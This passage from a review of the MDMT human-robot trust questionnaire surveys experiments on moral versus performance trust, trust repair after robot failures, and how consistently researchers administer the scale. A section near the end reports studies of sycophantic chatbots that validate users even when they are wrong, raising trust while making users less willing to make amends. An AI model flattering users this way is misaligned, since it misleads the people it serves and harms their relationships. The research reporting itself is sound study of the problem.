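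In their synthesis, Razin and Feigh conclude that people hold three kinds of expectation about a machine: that it is capable, that it will follow norms, and that it will support their goals. This falls between a two-dimensional and a five-dimensional account of trust. It separates something like Benevolent from something like Ethical, but Razin and Feigh warn that honesty could belong with either and that questionnaires may not distinguish the two. They also note that many questionnaires yield separate performance and reliability factors within capability, which gives some support to keeping Competent and Reliable apart.

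Razin and Feigh advise against the label "benevolence" because it may imply that a machine is kind, caring and capable of goodwill. "Kind" and "goodwill" are two of the four items in the MDMT's Benevolent subscale. But Razin and Feigh don't think researchers should ask only about capability. Across the studies they combined, overall trust was related to expectations about norms (a partial correlation of .40) almost as strongly as to expectations about capability (.47). The estimate for norms comes from five studies with very similar results, while many of their other estimates rest on one or two studies.

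Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert question in *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) whether trust in robots needs its own questionnaire. They sorted nearly all of the MDMT's items into Mayer and colleagues' categories of ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, they put Reliable and Competent under ability, and Ethical and Transparent under integrity. This shows that the wording overlaps, but people can still answer similar-looking items differently when rating a robot. Esterwood and colleagues recognize this and call for a proper comparison of such questionnaires across humans and machines, which nobody has yet made.

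Even if the subscales are distinct, a researcher may not need them. In *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) used a COVID-19 triage scenario to compare the MDMT with the Trust in Automated Systems scale, a popular 12-item questionnaire, and with a single question about trust. All three measures were about equally sensitive to changes in trust, and they concluded that one question can be enough when trust clearly breaks. The single question is probably the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know whether trust fell. The MDMT's extra items are useful only if they also show which kind of trust fell, and the study compared only overall sensitivity.

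Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, objects to how Malle and Ullman validated the questionnaire. Their participants read a sentence or so about a robot online, and their answers may not show how people would rate a robot they had interacted with. Korpan also doubts the quality of data from Mechanical Turk and notes that 76.5% of one validation sample described themselves as non-Hispanic white or Euro-American. Korpan proposes that the people a robot is meant to serve help write the questions, then try the robot and revise the questions.

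Korpan has no data showing that the subscales would behave differently in such a setting, and one-sentence stories could either overstate or understate how distinct the dimensions would be there. Each story isolates a single fact, which may make the dimensions look more distinct than they would in a kitchen, where people notice a robot's lateness, voice and manners together. But real contact also gives people more information, and they may come to see that a robot is honest but clumsy.

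In 2019, Ullman and Malle called for laboratory tests with real robots. One small experiment of this kind, *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), found that after a humanoid robot violated people's trust, moral trust fell significantly (*p* = .003) but performance trust did not (*p* = .07). The result is encouraging, but technical faults left only 14 usable participants, and .07 is close to the usual cutoff of .05. Performance trust may have changed too, and the study may have been too small to detect it. To show that the two kinds of trust responded differently, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two changes directly.

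## What have researchers found with it?

### Bad players and selfish ones

A robot can let its partner down by doing its job badly or by acting in its own interest. If people trust robots in two ways, these failures should lower different trust scores, even when the partner loses the same amount.

Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) designed a game to test this in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*. A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets. A red target takes 100 points from the team. A pink target does too, but it also adds 100 to the robot's own score. A robot that picks red targets looks incompetent and one that picks pink targets looks selfish, although the team loses the same amount either way. Paul Robinette, one of the designers, and others later ran a version of the game and found that selfishness lowered overall trust more than poor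 play did.

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment that adapted the game. People collected coins alongside Pepper, a humanoid robot they saw only as a picture. After three good rounds, Pepper either stopped finding coins or found plenty and kept them. Either way, the team scored nothing. Keeping the coins damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with Pepper again more than failing to find any.

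An early analysis of this experiment shows that a single trust score can hide differences in how people judge robots. It compared about 50 people whose robot had offered no apology or excuse. Overall trust on version 2 of the MDMT averaged 3.81 for the incompetent robot and 3.62 for the selfish one, which is not a significant difference. The averages were close because the selfish robot scored higher on Competent (5.05 against 3.90) but lower on Ethical (3.10 against 4.00), Transparent and Benevolent.

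Reliable scores showed a different pattern from Competent scores. The selfish robot scored slightly lower on Reliable (3.26 against 3.61), though the difference was not significant, and Robinette's group had seen the same pattern. They suggested that Reliable may depend more on moral trust than on performance trust. That fits the older view of Mayer and colleagues, who treated consistency as partly a matter of integrity. A robot that promises to share and then doesn't is unreliable for reasons unrelated to skill. If so, averaging Reliable and Competent into one performance score can also hide differences between them.

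Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) moved the comparison into a laboratory in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, using a real Pepper robot that played games with people and either played badly or cheated. Cheating lowered moral trust more, and bad play lowered performance trust more. These opposite patterns are better evidence for two kinds of trust than a drop in one score alone, because a general dislike of the robot would not produce them.

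### Can a robot win trust back?

In the online coin game, Pepper followed each failure with an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer to make up for it, or silence. Making up for the failure worked best, raising trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort. In the laboratory study, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. Apologies worked particularly well on people already inclined to trust robots, who became much more willing to work with Pepper again.

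The Danish experiment in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, which had usable data from 14 participants, also tested whether a robot could repair trust. A robot about 32 centimeters tall mimed or described words for a person to guess, with a chocolate at stake. Partway through, it became mean and played against its partner, and later it apologized. The paper reports that overall trust fell after the bad behavior (*p* = .005) and rose again after the apology (*p* = .01).

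The recovery in trust is hard to attribute to the apology, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and the robot behaved well after apologizing. Trust might have recovered just as well if the robot had stopped being unpleasant without apologizing.

### Trust while teaching

Trust can also grow as a robot learns. In a 2023 experiment by Vivienne Chi and Malle, 220 people taught a simulated robot over 15 trials and adjusted their trust to its progress. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), Chi and Malle tested whether teaching a robot affects trust differently from supervising it. They randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning to behave properly in a healthcare setting. The robot made many mistakes at first and almost none by the end.

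Teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes. They also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

However, the experimenters controlled the robot's progress, so the teachers probably took credit for improvement they had not caused. Their patience was justified because the robot did get better. The same patience could keep people trusting a robot for too long if it had stopped improving.

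### When one score hides something

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* gives the clearest case of the two performance subscales moving in opposite directions. A robot arm handed people a toy ice cream cone, once directly and once after a series of playful feints modeled on those of Turkish ice cream sellers. The analysis covered 90 people, all of whom experienced both handovers. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* reports effects as partial η², which is like the η² of the airport experiment but leaves out variation that other factors in the analysis explain:

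| Subscale | Change with the tricks | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Lower | .50 |
| Competent | Higher | .06 |
| Ethical | Lower | .15 |
| Transparent | Lower | .36 |
| Benevolent | Lower | .27 |

These results make sense because a robot that keeps snatching the cone away is hard to predict but needs some skill to do it. The tricks also hid the robot's intentions without seriously wronging anyone, which may be why Transparent changed more than Ethical. A single performance score would have shown only that people trusted the robot less.

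The rise in Competent was the smallest of the significant effects, and it disappeared when the researchers analyzed short, medium and long routines separately. The fall in Reliable was large for all three lengths. People also enjoyed the tricks more than the plain handover, even though they trusted the robot less.

In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), patients exercised with a robot instructor, in sessions with and without an interface that read their brain signals. Moral trust was almost the same with the interface (4.98) as without it (4.88). But Transparent was higher with the interface (5.8 against 5.23), and Reliable was lower (5.6 against 5.9). These differences between averages are modest and may not mean much, but they show how averaging the three moral subscales can hide most of a change in one of them, here Transparent.

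People also judge robots by the advice they give. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a human or a robot gave moral advice, recommending either action or inaction. Moral trust averaged 4.41 when the adviser recommended action and 3.80 for inaction. The Bayes factor was 65, meaning the data were 65 times as likely if the advice affected moral trust as if it didn't.

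People trusted the human adviser somewhat more than the robot overall (4.49 against 4.08), but the evidence for this was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.6. The gap looked wider when the advice was to do nothing, but the evidence for that difference was inconclusive.

### When the questionnaire shows little

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos in which a robot tells a user who has just come home that it is four o'clock and time for their medication, but the user remembers the dose as being at five. The researchers asked participants what they would do in the user's place. Some saw a sociable robot that greeted the user and remembered earlier conversations, and others saw a curt one. The robot also either explained where its information came from and gave its records, or just repeated the time.

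None of this significantly affected any of the five subscales. Even scores on the Transparent subscale did not change significantly (*p* = .75), although the researchers had varied the robot's transparency. They meant transparency in the engineering sense, but the subscale measures something closer to candor, and a robot that gives no explanation isn't necessarily hiding anything. Each version of the video had only 43 to 45 viewers, so the study could have missed small effects.

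The explanations did change what people thought had gone wrong. Without an explanation, half of the participants blamed a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time. With one, 22% blamed the user, and 35% thought someone else, such as a partner or child, had changed the robot's information.

Among people who chose one of the two times, 68% went with the robot. They gave it slightly higher scores than people who went with the user's memory did, on both performance trust (4.68 against 4.25) and moral trust (3.87 against 3.52), but the differences were not significant. People's choices varied much more with how they explained the mix-up. Of those who blamed the user, 87% went with the robot, compared with 34% of those who suspected that someone had changed the robot's information.

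The MDMT can't measure that suspicion because its items cover only the robot. A robot can be accurate, honest and kind and still announce the wrong time because a grandchild changed the schedule. Participants only imagined the choice, though, and took no actual pills.

Researchers can ask about more than one trustee. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one robot two personas, Ping and Pong. For one group of participants, Ping controlled the head and Pong the gripper. For a second group, the two personas shared the whole body, and a third group met a robot with a single persona. The robot made planned mistakes in two tasks, dropping a block in one and sweeping a row of blocks off a table in the other. Only 36 people provided usable data, 12 in each group.

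Scores on the Reliable and Competent subscales both fell after the mistakes, so the two gave much the same information here. There was no clear evidence that dividing the robot between two personas protected trust in either of them. However, eight of 12 people blamed Pong alone for the dropped block when Pong controlled the gripper, and eight of 12 blamed both personas when they shared the body.

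Four participants seemed to have confused the names Ping and Pong, so Moore and colleagues swapped those participants' answers for the two and ran the analysis again. In the new analysis, Pong's reliability score fell from 4.53 to 3.10, and Ping's showed no clear change. They had hoped for this result, but they made the correction after seeing the data and rightly call the finding preliminary. The study would be worth repeating with names that don't sound alike.

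### Chatbots that flatter people

Researchers have also used the questionnaire to study chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and validate them. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and a chatbot's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't.

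After the live conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, by 0.43 points for performance and 0.45 for morality on the 0-to-7 scale. Because the two kinds of trust rose almost equally, a single score would have shown the main result.

The experiment with written replies gave slight evidence that moral trust and performance trust scores can change separately. Making the chatbot sound like a close friend affected moral trust, although the effect depended on whether the chatbot took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues report no such effect on performance trust.

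In the live experiment, the researchers had instructed the less agreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some of the trust gap may therefore reflect people's dislike of being condemned, and a chatbot that gently presented both sides might have lost less trust or none.

A year later, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third saw a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

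The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered performance trust by 0.11. The researchers don't report a test of the difference between the moral and performance effects, though it makes sense that a warning about flattery would affect moral trust more. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

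The warnings' effects on trust and influence differed less than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they reduced performance trust, though these changes were not statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals included reductions of about 0.2, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The most severe warning could plausibly have increased willingness to make amends by no more than 0.09.

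Even so, the study is a useful caution against treating a fall in MDMT scores as protection, because people can think less of a chatbot and still be persuaded by it.

Sycophancy also shows that moral trust can differ greatly from the qualities it is supposed to reflect. People gave higher moral ratings to a sycophantic chatbot, even though telling everyone they are right is hardly candid, and leaving people less willing to apologize may not do them much good. In 2025, Malle proposed what language models would need in order to be ethical, transparent and benevolent. Users' ratings can't show whether a model meets such requirements, because users may be rating how pleasant it was to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

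### How widely do researchers use it, and how consistently?

Groups in Canada, South Korea, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have used the MDMT, so its use extends well beyond Brown. *Science* published the sycophancy experiments in 2026, which may bring the questionnaire to many people who don't study robots. But researchers administer it in different ways:

| Study | Response scale | Option to decline an item | Trust scores reported |
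|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 7 | "Does Not Fit" | All five subscales |
| *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* | 1 to 7, agreement | None mentioned | All five subscales |
| Moore and colleagues | 1 to 7, agreement | "Not applicable" | Reliable and Competent |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0 to 7 | None mentioned | Performance and moral trust, from ten items |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 0 to 7 | None mentioned | Performance and moral trust |

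Most of these differences do little harm within a study. For example, if people can't decline to rate an item, someone who thinks no chatbot can have integrity still has to pick a number. Random assignment should spread such people evenly across the groups, so their answers are more likely to obscure a real difference between groups than to create a false one.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable, because only some of the averages leave out people who would rather not answer. Wang and colleagues and Moore and colleagues let people decline items, but neither group reports how often people declined.

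Cheng and colleagues used two items for each of the five subscales, much like the questionnaire's short form, but reported only the two broad scores. That is reasonable when trust is one of several outcomes. However, the broad scores don't show whether flattery makes a chatbot seem kinder without making it seem more honest, which the study's very large sample could have shown.

Other researchers still choose different questionnaires. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study of robots that hold conversations while working with people, used two established trust scales. The first has an item on what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the second has one on whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy. The MDMT has no item about unease, so the second scale may well be better for studying a robot arm that moves close to someone's hands.

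An older scale is harder to justify in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies how robots can tailor their behavior to each user. Its four trust items, adapted from the Trust in Automated Systems scale, cover whether the robot is reliable, whether the person trusts it and has confidence in it, and whether it "is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms." The researchers average the answers into one score, although a user who doubts a robot's manners presumably wants different things from it than one who doubts its reliability.
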